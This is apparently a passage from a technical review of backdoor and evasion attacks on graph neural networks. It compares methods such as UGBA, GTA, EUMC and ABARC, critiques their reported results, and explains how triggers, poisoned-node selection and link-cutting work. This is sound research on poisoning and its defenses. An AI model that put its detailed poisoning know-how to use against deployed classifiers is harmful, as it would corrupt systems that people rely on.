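A larger feature budget doesn't always raise the success rate. For the hardest target class on Cora, GB-IG's rate falls from 80% to 78% when the budget rises from 100 features to 200.

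### When the attacker doesn't know the weights

The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights and has to compute the trigger from a surrogate model. In this test, the surrogate used the same dataset as the victim's network but differed in its initial weights, data split and layers. On BlogCatalog, with 200 features and the first class as the target, LGCB's success rate fell from 94.80% to 60.76%. Across all six classes, the average fell from 91.4% to 56.6%. Using 400 features raised it only to 73.2%.

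The fall on Cora was smaller, from 85.3% to 75.8% for 50 features. One possible reason is that BlogCatalog has 8,189 features and only about 520 training nodes, so two networks can fit the data equally well with different weights on individual features. LGCB works on another network only if that network happens to have learned similar weights, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data can teach the victim's network to respond to the trigger.

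### Evasion attacks with injected nodes

Other researchers also inject nodes after training but don't call the result a backdoor. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) designed their attack, *TDGIA*, for the rules of the 2020 KDD-CUP competition. The attacker may add up to 500 nodes, with up to 100 links each, to a citation network of 659,574 nodes, without access to the victim's model. The goal is to cause as many errors as possible on the test nodes, regardless of which wrong class the model predicts.

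TDGIA links the new nodes to test nodes that have few neighbors and that a surrogate model classifies confidently. It then adjusts the new nodes' features to lower the surrogate's confidence. Once the confidence for a test node is low enough, the attack drops that node from the optimization and continues with the others. Against the competition's 12 best defenses, TDGIA lowered average accuracy, weighted toward the stronger defenses, from 68.57% to 60.49%. The most damaging competition entry lowered it to 64.87%.

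In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced AGIA, which uses gradients to choose injected nodes' links as well as their features. They found that defenses can often neutralize injected nodes by cutting links between dissimilar nodes, so they also introduced HAO, an optional term that favors injected nodes that resemble their neighbors. In a test on selected nodes of OGB-arxiv, AGIA lowered the accuracy of the strongest similarity-based defense from 69.41% to 66.19% without HAO and to 38.84% with it.

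The attack most similar to LGCB is in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020). The attacker controls a few existing nodes of the target class and links fake nodes to them, choosing the fake nodes' features so that an unmodified GCN will assign the target class to any node linked to the controlled ones. With three controlled nodes and six fake nodes, the attack worked about 83% of the time on average across three datasets. Dai, Zhu and Luo classify it as an evasion attack.

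### Four criteria for a backdoor

Chen, Peng and colleagues give a backdoor attacker the usual two aims, which suggest a simple argument for the name:

1. An attack is a backdoor if the trigger makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class and the model predicts as before when the trigger is absent.
2. LGCB does both.
3. Therefore, LGCB is a backdoor.

The LGCB paper also argues that earlier attacks on graphs aren't backdoors, because they usually tailor a change to each node and accept any wrong class. This gives three criteria for a backdoor: the attacker chooses the class, the model behaves normally without the trigger, and one trigger works on many nodes. A fourth criterion is that the attacker plants something during training. The paper's own general description of backdoor attacks includes a retraining stage, which LGCB skips.

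The table applies all four to the attacks above and to three that poison the training graph: SBA, GTA and UGBA. In UGBA, by Dai, Lin and colleagues, a trained generator gives each node a trigger that resembles it.

| Attack | Planted in training | One trigger for many nodes | Chosen class | Normal without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGCB | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, automatically |
| Dai, Zhu and Luo's attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except near the controlled nodes |
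| TDGIA and AGIA | No | No | No | Yes, automatically |
| SBA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must be measured |
| GTA and UGBA | Yes | No | Yes | Must be measured |

Normal behavior without the trigger is a weak criterion for attacks that don't change the model, because removing the trigger always restores the original predictions. The criterion is informative only when the attacker has changed the training, as in UGBA, which lowers clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv from 65.5% to 64.1%.

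Pushing nodes into a class the attacker chose isn't enough to make an attack a backdoor either. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) had already described such attacks without calling them backdoors.

Requiring one trigger for many nodes would exclude GTA and UGBA, which researchers generally call backdoors. The version of LGCB that avoids unusual feature combinations doesn't use one trigger for all nodes either, because the allowed features depend on the target. Requiring only one generator for many nodes would include G-NIA, a node-injection attack summarized in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025). G-NIA also uses a trained network to generate its nodes and links, but Dai, Lin and colleagues count it as an evasion attack.

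Only planting separates the attacks that researchers agree are backdoors from those they agree are not.

### The dispute over the name

Work on other kinds of neural networks mostly makes the same distinction. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), an attacker without a backdoor has to find features that already sway the model, while a backdoor attacker introduces such a feature during training. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) separates the two attacks by whether the attacker can change the model and whether one perturbation works on all inputs. LGCB counts as a backdoor attack by one of these criteria but not by the other.

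Some researchers use the word "backdoor" more loosely. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a clean model on many inputs, as a "ghost" backdoor. It still distinguishes a patch, whose pattern depends on the model, from a planted trigger, whose pattern the attacker can choose freely. It adds that planted triggers usually succeed more often than patches.

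That last difference is not a reliable test. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) built universal triggers for unmodified image classifiers, with an average success rate of 97.5% on the CIFAR-100 dataset. They refer to "natural backdoors" in clean models but call their own method a hijacking attack.

The best argument for calling LGCB a backdoor is that the attacker may be the model's developer. Chen, Peng and colleagues consider a malicious developer who supplies a trained model to others. The developer knows the weights and can compute a trigger for every class before handing the model over. The developer can then change the prediction for almost any node by adding one neighbor, which to the customer is much the same as a planted backdoor.

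*Attack by Yourself* (2024) lists three advantages of backdoors over other attacks on graphs: no further optimization at test time, control over the predicted class, and normal behavior until the trigger appears. LGCB also has all three, and it can target every class at once without any loss of clean accuracy. Planting several triggers is harder. In the Flickr tests in *Attack by Yourself*, UGBA's success rate fell from 99.7% with one target class to 49.2% with four and 24.7% with seven.

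But in this scenario, anyone who has the weights can compute the same trigger as the developer. That includes the customer, who could then watch for new nodes with those features. A planted trigger can be an arbitrary pattern that can't be computed as directly from the weights.

Planting a backdoor can also leave traces in the model. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found that universal perturbations can be smaller on backdoored image classifiers than on clean ones, and used this difference to detect backdoors in tests on 240 models. LGCB attacks a clean model without changing it, so there is no such difference to detect.

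LGCB is therefore more accurately called a targeted universal evasion attack. Its results show how strongly an injected node can influence a GCN, but not how well a GCN can learn a trigger from poisoned data.

### What poisoning adds

Dai, Lin and colleagues compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA on models with three defenses, and the table shows the attack success rates they reported. Prune removes links between dissimilar nodes, GNNGuard also uses similarity to limit the effect of suspicious links, and RobustGCN is designed to make the network's internal representations more stable.

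| Dataset | Defense | TDGIA | AGIA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | Prune | 77.01% | 77.22% | 99.91% |
| Flickr | RobustGCN | 78.61% | 78.61% | 99.23% |
| Flickr | GNNGuard | 55.68% | 56.01% | 99.91% |
| OGB-arxiv | Prune | 66.17% | 66.33% | 94.05% |
| OGB-arxiv | RobustGCN | 73.87% | 74.00% | 95.39% |
| OGB-arxiv | GNNGuard | 42.27% | 42.58% | 96.88% |

UGBA outperforms the other two attacks in every comparison, but the results don't isolate the effect of poisoning. UGBA's attacker can alter the training graph and its labels, while the other two attackers act only at test time. That extra access is what we want to evaluate, but the attacks also differ in several other ways.

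UGBA's triggers have to resemble their targets, which helps them get past Prune and GNNGuard. TDGIA has no such requirement, and the description of AGIA in this comparison doesn't mention HAO. Much of UGBA's lead over AGIA against GNNGuard may come from this similarity, since the lead is 44 points on Flickr and 54 on OGB-arxiv against GNNGuard, but only about 21 on both datasets against RobustGCN.

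Dai, Lin and colleagues also don't say whether they adapted TDGIA and AGIA, which normally have no target class, to aim for UGBA's target class or counted any wrong prediction as a success. The scores look more like error rates. Without an attack, models misclassify about 54% of Flickr's nodes and 35% of OGB-arxiv's, not far below TDGIA's 55.68% and 42.27% against GNNGuard. If the scores are error rates, the two evasion attacks achieved very little against this defense, and their scores are not comparable with UGBA's.

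The budgets may differ as well. Dai, Lin and colleagues say UGBA requires very little extra, citing the 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. But at test time each target gets its own trigger of up to three nodes, so targeting a tenth of the graph could take up to 50,000 trigger nodes. TDGIA's original budget was 500 nodes, each shared among up to 100 targets, which greatly reduces a node's influence weight on each target. The comparison doesn't report how many nodes TDGIA and AGIA could inject.

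Testing UGBA's own triggers on a model trained on the clean graph would show how much of UGBA's success comes from evasion, but this control is missing.

SBA gives better evidence that poisoning itself can create a response, because its triggers have random features that weren't optimized against a model. In a test of GraphSAGE on OGB-arxiv, Dai, Lin and colleagues found that SBA-Gen succeeded 0.08% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes, 32.1% with 400 and 85.9% with 2,400. Since the triggers stayed random, the increase must come from training. LGCB cannot make a random pattern work, because it can only use features that the model already associates with the target class.

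## Planting the trigger by poisoning the training graph

To plant a backdoor, the attacker attaches triggers to selected training nodes and labels those nodes with the target class. After the victim trains a network on this graph, the attacker can change the prediction for a new node by attaching a trigger to it.

UGBA and several later attacks poison unlabeled nodes in the training graph, so the attacker adds wrong labels but doesn't have to overwrite correct ones. On a social network, the attacker could do this by reporting users whom nobody has reviewed yet.

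### Why the network learns the association

Take the linearized two-layer network again, with a trigger that consists of one node with features $x_g$. For a poisoned node $v$, let $s_v$ be the trigger's influence weight, $r_v$ the weighted sum of all other features in the receptive field, and $p_v$ the probability that the network currently gives to the target class. With the usual cross-entropy loss and learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the poisoned nodes changes $w_t$, the weights for the target class, by

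$$\eta \sum_{v \in V_P} (1-p_v)\,(r_v + s_v x_g).$$

The $r_v$ part differs from node to node, and honestly labeled nodes with similar features push the weights the other way. If no honest node has features like the trigger's, nothing pushes back against the $x_g$ part, so it accumulates over nodes and over steps. On a new node where the trigger has influence weight $s'$, a single step raises the score of the target class by about

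$$\eta\, s'\, \|x_g\|^2 \sum_{v \in V_P} (1-p_v)\, s_v,$$

as long as the trigger's features don't overlap with those of ordinary nodes. The same step lowers the trigger's scores for the other classes.

Some poisoned nodes therefore affect training more than others. A poisoned node with two neighbors contributes about 3.2 times as much as one with 20, because the trigger's influence weight on it is that much larger. A node that the network already places in the target class contributes almost nothing, because $1-p_v$ is close to zero. Training code also usually averages the loss over all labeled nodes, so a fixed number of poisoned nodes has less effect on a larger graph.

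The network can also fit the poisoned labels by memorizing the poisoned nodes from their own features instead of learning the trigger. The trigger will then have little effect on new nodes. Memorizing should be easier for an unusual node than for one that resembles many unpoisoned nodes.

When each node gets its own trigger, $\|x_g\|^2$ becomes the dot product between the new trigger's features and those of the trigger on $v$. Training on one trigger then helps another work only to the extent that their features overlap.

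### The attacker's problem and the victim's problem

The attacker wants the best triggers for a model that doesn't exist yet and that will depend on those triggers. In its general form, this is an optimization problem with two levels:

$$\min_{V_P,\,\theta_g} \; \sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(v \oplus g_v),\, y_t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell(f_\theta(v), y_v) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell(f_\theta(v \oplus g_v), y_t), \qquad |V_P| \le \Delta_P, \quad |g_v| \le \Delta_g.$$

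In the upper line, the attacker chooses the poisoned nodes $V_P$ and the trigger generator's parameters $\theta_g$ to minimize the sum, which is small when the trained model assigns triggered nodes to the target class. The attacker hasn't seen the eventual targets, so it uses the unlabeled training nodes $V_U$ in their place.

In the lower line, the victim minimizes the same training loss as before, and the solution $\theta^*$ is the trained model. This solution depends on the attacker's choices because they determine the training graph. The attack budget allows at most $\Delta_P$ poisoned nodes and at most $\Delta_g$ nodes per trigger. UGBA also requires linked nodes to have similar features.

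Solving this problem exactly would require training a new model for every possible set of poisoned nodes and every change to the generator. UGBA, by Dai and colleagues, instead chooses the poisoned nodes before generating any triggers. It then alternates between training the surrogate for five steps on the poisoned graph and updating the generator once. Each generator update treats the surrogate as fixed, although different triggers would also change what the surrogate learns.

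These shortcuts reduce the computation the attack needs. Training on OGB-arxiv took 41.8 seconds on one GPU, compared with 37.7 seconds for GTA. The attacker can then use the trained generator to attack each new target in about 0.0017 seconds.

### What the generator contributes

UGBA's generator is a small network that takes only the features of the node under attack as input. It turns them into a hidden vector, then uses one linear map to produce the features of the trigger nodes and another to produce the links among them. A link must be present or absent, so the generator rounds the link values to 0 or 1 when it builds the trigger but uses the unrounded values to compute gradients.

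A generator trained against a surrogate favors features that the surrogate already associates with the target class. A victim's network trained on the same data is likely to form similar associations, so the false labels partly agree with the rest of the data and the network has less to learn. Under the formula above, a trigger that already raises $p_v$ reduces the poisoned node's effect on training, but a smaller effect is also enough.

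Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned graph also matters because a generator fitted to a clean surrogate could exploit only the associations learned from clean data. With a poisoned surrogate, the generator can also reinforce the response that earlier triggers have begun to create, which pushes the triggers on different nodes toward shared features.

### How many poisoned nodes the attack needs

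Dai and colleagues varied the number of poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv to see how large a budget the older attacks need. The attacks chose these nodes at random, each trigger had three nodes, and the victim's network was GraphSAGE. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
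| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

GTA's generator helps most when few nodes are poisoned. With 80 poisoned nodes, SBA's fixed triggers have no effect, while GTA succeeds more than a third of the time. GTA needs 2,400 poisoned nodes to reach a 94.8% success rate. That is only 1.4% of the graph's nodes, but a much larger share of its labeled nodes.

SBA-Gen does better than SBA-Samp at every budget, perhaps because SBA-Samp copies its features from real nodes. Unpoisoned nodes with similar features but different labels would then counteract what the network learns from the trigger. SBA-Gen draws each feature at random, so its feature combinations are less likely to occur elsewhere in the graph.

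The SBA figures are approximate. In another test with 2,400 poisoned nodes and apparently the same settings, Dai and colleagues report 61.0% for SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen, both about 15 points lower. GTA's figure is the same in both tests.

### UGBA's choice of nodes

Dai and colleagues argue that random selection wastes part of the budget because it can pick several very similar nodes. UGBA instead selects nodes that represent different parts of the graph.

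It first trains a GCN on the honest labels and takes the network's internal representation $h_v$ of each unlabeled node, which reflects both the node's features and its neighborhood. It leaves out the nodes that this GCN assigns to the target class. Within each remaining class, it groups the nodes into $K$ clusters with K-means, a standard method that assigns every node to the nearest of $K$ centers. The score of a node in the cluster with center $h_c$ is

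$$m(v) = \|h_v - h_c\| + \lambda \deg(v),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the node's degree counts. Each cluster supplies the same number of poisoned nodes, $\Delta_P / ((C-1)K)$, for a dataset with $C$ classes. On OGB-arxiv, a budget of 160 comes to about four nodes for each of the 39 non-target classes. On Cora, ten nodes have to cover six classes.

The distance term favors typical nodes. If the trigger can push a typical node into the target class, it will probably also work on the many nodes that resemble it. A typical node is also harder to memorize, because many unpoisoned nodes share its features but not its new label, so the network is more likely to rely on the trigger.

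The degree term is there because the node closest to a center may have many neighbors. Dai and colleagues worry that a false label on such a node would harm predictions for its neighbors, lowering clean accuracy and making the attack easier to notice. The influence weight is another reason, because a trigger is weaker on a well-connected node and the network learns less from it.

Both terms therefore call for a low score. Yet Dai and colleagues write that UGBA selects the nodes with the highest scores, and they repeat this in their description of the full algorithm. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.01$ and a cluster has three candidates:

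| Candidate | Distance to center | Degree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8 | 3 | 0.83 |
| C | 2.0 | 100 | 3.00 |

B, a fairly typical node with few neighbors, has the lowest score, and C, an unusual node with many neighbors, has the highest. Under the argument, an attacker should avoid nodes like C. The wording is probably a mistake, perhaps from a version of the score with a minus sign. Dai and colleagues don't specify the direction of the ranking in the README for their code. But their repository includes the poisoned nodes selected for each dataset, so anyone reproducing the attack can compare the degrees of these nodes with those of the nodes left out.

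### How much the selection helps

With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, UGBA averaged a 96.59% success rate across GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, compared with 75.01% for GTA. Against GraphSAGE alone, UGBA reached 91.0%, more than GTA reached with 800 poisoned nodes in the budget experiment.

The results for the separate networks are more mixed. The table gives the success rates without a defense.

| Dataset | GCN: GTA | GCN: UGBA | GraphSAGE: GTA | GraphSAGE: UGBA | GAT: GTA | GAT: UGBA |
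|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 92.7% | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Flickr | 99.9% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 66.2% | 96.5% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% | 98.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

On Cora and Flickr, GTA did as well as UGBA or better against GCN and GraphSAGE, even though it chose its nodes at random. UGBA's higher average on these two datasets comes entirely from GAT, where GTA's results had standard deviations of 28 and 35 points. (The table also disagrees with Dai and colleagues' summary for Pubmed, which gives UGBA an average of 92.27%. The three separate results average 97.4%.)

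Careful selection could plausibly matter most on OGB-arxiv, where 160 nodes have to represent 39 non-target classes. UGBA leads GTA there by 24 points for GCN and 36 for GraphSAGE. UGBA's similarity constraint is unlikely to explain this lead, since it restricts UGBA's triggers but not GTA's. But the two attacks may also train their generators differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of node selection.

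In an ablation to isolate the effect of UGBA's node selection, Dai and colleagues replaced it with random selection on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv and tuned this variant separately. They report that the full attack succeeded more often than the variant, with and without defenses, and that its results varied much less between runs. They don't give the size of the gain in their discussion. The lower variance also helps an attacker who can poison the graph only once.

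A larger trigger can also strengthen the attack. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded 83.0% of the time with one trigger node and 98.9% with two, but a third, fourth or fifth node brought no further gain. The similarity constraint may explain the jump, because it applies to each link separately. If only one trigger node is linked to the target, the second has to resemble the first but not the target, so it can differ more from the target. The increase in influence weight is too small to explain the jump, since in this arrangement the second node raises the total weight only from 0.265 to 0.286 on a target with two other neighbors.

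### Central nodes or ordinary ones

Unlike UGBA, which prefers low-degree nodes, Sheng, Chen and colleagues' *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger* (2021) proposes choosing the most central nodes, reasoning that they pass information to more of the graph. It scores each node by a weighted average of its degree and its closeness centrality, which is high for nodes that are a short distance from all others.

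In a test by Sheng and colleagues, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with the highest-scoring nodes, 94.2% with random nodes and 88.4% with the lowest-scoring ones. This is weak evidence that choosing high-scoring nodes helps. The percentages correspond to 67, 65 and 61 of 69 test graphs, so the advantage over random selection appears to be two graphs. The 97.1% is also the best result they list for the unmodified trigger on this dataset and network, where the average was 85.9%.

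The test also concerns where in a graph to place the trigger. Sheng and colleagues classify whole graphs, and their trigger replaces some of the nodes in each graph. In that setting, a well-connected position helps the trigger influence the prediction for the whole graph. UGBA's rule instead determines which training examples carry a false label, and a well-connected node mainly dilutes the trigger.

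When Dai and colleagues ran Sheng and colleagues' attack on Pubmed, it succeeded 55.1% of the time against a GCN, compared with 96.3% for UGBA. They attribute the difference to how UGBA selects nodes. But UGBA also generates a tailored trigger for each node, while the other attack starts from a random graph, so we can't tell from the gap which selection rule is better.

Even in attacks on whole graphs, researchers disagree about whether to place triggers on central nodes. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that triggers on high-degree nodes are easy to detect. Its attack chooses trigger positions at random and uses a number of trigger nodes proportional to the size of the graph.

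### Typical nodes or uncertain ones

Recent attacks on node classification more often select nodes whose class is uncertain. Many are clean-label attacks, which place triggers only on nodes that already belong to the target class and leave every label correct.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, used feature triggers, but their selection rule would work for attached triggers too. They train a surrogate and score each node of the target class by

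$$-\big(p_v + \beta \deg(v)\big),$$

where $p_v$ is the surrogate's confidence in the target class. The attack takes the highest scores, and the minus sign ensures that these belong to nodes with low confidence and low degree. With their setting of $\beta = 0.01$, one additional neighbor counts as much as one percentage point of confidence. Xia and colleagues compared this rule with random selection on three datasets, using a third of their normal number of poisoned nodes, and report that it did much better.

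*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar rule for clean-label attacks with attached triggers. Its score favors target-class nodes for which the surrogate gives that class a low probability and spreads the remaining probability over many classes. According to the paper, when a node has typical features of the target class, the network can predict that class from those features alone, so the trigger never becomes important for the prediction.

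UGBA picks typical nodes and clean-label attacks pick atypical ones, but both favor nodes whose own features don't explain their label, because $1-p_v$ is large for these nodes. UGBA changes the labels, so a typical node of another class has a very low $p_v$ and affects training a lot. Clean-label attacks keep the labels, so a typical node of the target class has a $p_v$ near 1 and affects training very little.

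*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) is harder to fit into this explanation. Its attack, TAGBD, targets graphs whose nodes carry text. It changes labels, as UGBA does, but selects nodes near the boundary between classes, on the grounds that they are easier to redirect. It also selects nodes from every class so that the poisoned nodes look less concentrated.

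According to the formula, a node that is easy to redirect contributes less to learning the trigger. With $p_v = 0.4$, the factor $1-p_v$ is 0.6, compared with 0.99 for a node with $p_v = 0.01$. But the formula describes only one training step, and a network may never fit false labels on very typical nodes if there are only a few of them. Uncertain nodes could then work better at the smallest budgets. Settling this would require comparing both rules with the same triggers and budget.

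### Several target classes at once

Newer work also lets an attacker choose from more target classes. EUMC, the attack in *Attack by Yourself*, chooses the poisoned nodes with UGBA's clustering but assigns each a random target class. It replaces the generator with a pool of triggers for each class.

To build the pool, EUMC samples hundreds of small subgraphs from the training graph, attaches each one to the poisoned nodes, and measures how much a clean GCN's average class probabilities change. A subgraph that raises the probability of a class by more than 0.2 becomes a candidate trigger for that class, and the pool keeps up to 40 per class. The triggers therefore already work as evasion attacks before EUMC improves them by training against a surrogate, using the same two-level method as UGBA. For each node, EUMC uses the trigger whose features are most similar to the node's.

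The table shows success rates without a defense, averaged over all target classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes | SBA | GTA | UGBA | EUMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 14.3% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 33.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 96.4% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 14.3% | 93.1% | 24.6% | 90.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 2.5% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 83.8% |

SBA's scores equal one divided by the number of classes, which is what a useless trigger would get. UGBA's 24.6% on Flickr is only about ten percentage points above that level.

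UGBA's failure may come from its similarity constraint, which requires it to produce seven triggers that all resemble the same node but lead to seven different predictions. *Attack by Yourself* instead attributes the failure to UGBA's generator being too simple to handle many classes, but GTA also uses a generator and did better than EUMC on Flickr. The clustering is also an unlikely cause, because EUMC uses it too. GTA's triggers are easy to remove because it lacks the similarity constraint, and its score on Flickr fell to 15.0% when the victim pruned links between dissimilar nodes.

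EUMC's ablation on Flickr supports the use of real subgraphs. Starting from random features lowered the average success rate from 89.4% to 61.5%, while random links lowered it only to 82.0%. The ablation doesn't include random selection of the poisoned nodes.

### When the victim trains differently

All these attacks rely on the surrogate learning roughly what the victim's network will learn. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) tested this dependence by fitting triggers to an ordinary GCN on Pubmed and using them against networks trained in other ways. GTA succeeded 88.8% of the time against a GCN but 31.5% against GRACE, which first learns representations without labels by comparing altered copies of the graph. GTA reached 21.3% and UGBA 38.2% against GraphPrompt, which adapts a pre-trained network by learning a small additional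 input.

Pubmed has three classes, so a trigger with no effect could still succeed about a third of the time. GraphPrompt also classified poorly in this test, with 43.3% accuracy on clean data. Still, UGBA's careful choice of nodes evidently helped little when the surrogate was wrong.

Liu and Li's own attack, CP-GBA, goes back to choosing poisoned nodes at random and uses clustering to choose the triggers instead. It samples subgraphs around nodes of the target class, groups them with K-means and keeps the most representative ones as a trigger pool. It then trains a classifier and prompts on top of a fixed pre-trained network, adjusting the triggers so that they still work as the classifier and prompts change. Liu and Li report that these triggers transfer to other training methods better than the triggers of earlier attacks do.

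## Triggers written into a node's own features

A feature trigger changes some of the numbers in a node's own feature vector and leaves the rest of the graph alone. If $D$ is the set of features that carry the trigger, a triggered node has the features

$$x'_v = x_v + \delta_v, \qquad \delta_v[k] = 0 \ \text{ for every feature } k \notin D.$$

The attacker makes such a change to the poisoned nodes before training and a similar change to each target node later.

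### What the attacker has to control

A feature trigger requires editing the target's own attributes, so it suits attackers who want to disguise their own account but not those who want to get a stranger flagged.

The same condition applies during training. Most of these attacks choose the poisoned nodes from the whole graph, so the attacker must be able to edit other people's accounts or tamper with the stored data. An attacker with neither kind of access can only poison accounts they have opened themselves.

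A feature trigger adds no suspicious links for a defender to find, but the attacker can't strengthen it by linking several trigger nodes to the same target. It has to work through the weight the model gives the node's own features, which shrinks as the node gains neighbors. The attacker can compensate by changing more features, making larger changes, or cutting the target's links.

### Does it matter which features carry the trigger?

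In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) tested whether an explanation method can find the best features for the trigger. They used GraphLIME, which fits a simple nonlinear model to the neighborhood of one node and ranks the features by how well they account for the predictions there. They then compared setting the most important 10% of the node's features to 1 with setting the least important 10% or a random 10%.

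Their datasets were Cora and CiteSeer, another citation network, and the victim's network was a GAT. They labeled 20% of the nodes for training and poisoned 15% of these, or about 81 nodes on Cora. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Features that carry the trigger | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.01% | 96.35% |
| Most important | 84.11% | 95.28% |
| Least important | 84.22% | 96.26% |

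The choice of features made almost no difference, and random features did best on both datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.23 points. Xu and colleagues recommend the least important features because they expect a defender to overlook changes to them, but they didn't test this against any detector.

The trigger's size probably explains why the choice of words matters so little. On Cora, 10% of the features is 143 words, while the average paper has about 18. A node with that many extra words looks unlike any other node, whichever words they are, so the network can easily learn to recognize it. A defender could also find it by counting words.

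The attack did much worse when *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* retested it against a GAT, succeeding 74.54% of the time on Cora and 40.24% on CiteSeer. The attacker in the retest had access to 5% of all nodes, and 80% of the nodes were in the training set, so false labels made up at most about 6% of the training data instead of 15%. This could explain the lower success rates, but not why clean accuracy on Cora fell by 20.48 points, about nine times the largest drop in the original experiment.

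### Cutting links so that the trigger counts for more

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) presented NFTA in *Feature-Based Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*. This attack also relabels nodes after changing some of their features. In their experiments, the triggers could distort a dataset's features so much that the network had trouble classifying both poisoned and clean nodes.

The influence weights suggest one way this can happen. Message passing also carries the trigger to the poisoned node's neighbors. On the ring, a node's features count two-thirds as much in each neighbor's output as in its own. If a neighbor is correctly labeled with another class, training on that label associates the trigger with that class. This conflicts with the association learned from the poisoned node, and the neighbor also becomes harder to classify.

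NFTA compensates by adjusting the graph's structure. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, describe the aim as keeping nodes similar to their neighbors after the attacker has changed the labels. (Their own attack and that of Xia and colleagues also use feature triggers but leave every label correct.)

Cutting links helps the attacker by stopping the trigger from spreading to honestly labeled neighbors and by raising the poisoned node's weight on itself. For a node with 20 neighbors that each have 20 neighbors of their own, removing all but two of the node's links triples its weight on itself, from 0.048 to 0.143. With no links left, the weight is 1, and the network classifies the node by its own features alone.

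#### ABARC: limits on the features, cuts to the graph

The attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, called ABARC, combines link removal with limits on how odd the trigger may look. It uses another explanation method, GNNExplainer, to rank the features of each node. It then takes the top 30% and sets them all to one shared value, starting from their average and raising it as far as three constraints allow:

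- The cosine similarity between the node's old and new features has to stay above 0.5.
- The new value has to lie within the range that the feature takes on other nodes.
- The new value has to be of the right type, so a feature that counts something stays a whole number.

In the paper's worked example, a node has features for ten possible words. Two of its three most important features are 1 and the third is 0, so their average is 0.67. The attack sets all three to 1, which adds one word. The similarity between the old and new features is 0.82.

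The constraints are much harder to meet with a full-size trigger. If a paper has $k$ words and the trigger raises the total to $n$, the similarity between the old and new vectors is $\sqrt{k/n}$. On Cora, a trigger that covers 30% of the features has 430 words, so the similarity for a paper with 18 words is at most $\sqrt{18/430}$, or about 0.20. It stays above 0.5 only if the total is below 72 words.

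The reported settings therefore seem incompatible on Cora, at least if the trigger switches its features on. In the experiments, moving the similarity threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 also hardly affected the attack. The paper's explanation is that changing a subset of so many features barely affects similarity, but in vectors as sparse as Cora's, such changes affect it substantially. It seems more likely that the constraint wasn't working as described.

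The last step removes links between the triggered node and its neighbors. One sentence in the paper describes the attack as cutting links to neighbors whose similarity is above 0.5, but in the equation, algorithm and worked example, the attack cuts links to those below 0.5. Cutting the links below 0.5 makes more sense, because dissimilar neighbors dilute the trigger most.

On Cora, this rule probably removes nearly every link. A triggered paper with 430 words can reach a similarity of 0.5 only with a neighbor that has at least 108 words, which in practice means another triggered paper. Even without a trigger, the average similarity between a Cora node and its combined neighbors is only 0.18. In the experiments, the attack also succeeded more often as the threshold rose, as we'd expect if it works by removing neighbors.

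ABARC succeeded between 95.85% and 100% of the time on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr against GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.85 points. But these results may largely describe nodes that the attack has cut off from the graph. The attacker also needs to delete the target's existing links, which is difficult in a citation network because the links are part of the published record.

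The paper admits that its limits are broad and don't account for what the features mean. In a molecule, for example, an atom's features must be compatible with its chemical bonds, and the attack can't meet that condition and still succeed often.

#### BAFT: features borrowed from the target class

BAFT, the attack in Chen, Bin and Zhao (2025), *Stealthy graph backdoor attack based on feature trigger*, samples the features of nodes in the target class and selects trigger features by how often they occur there. Because these features are common on real nodes, each looks ordinary on its own.

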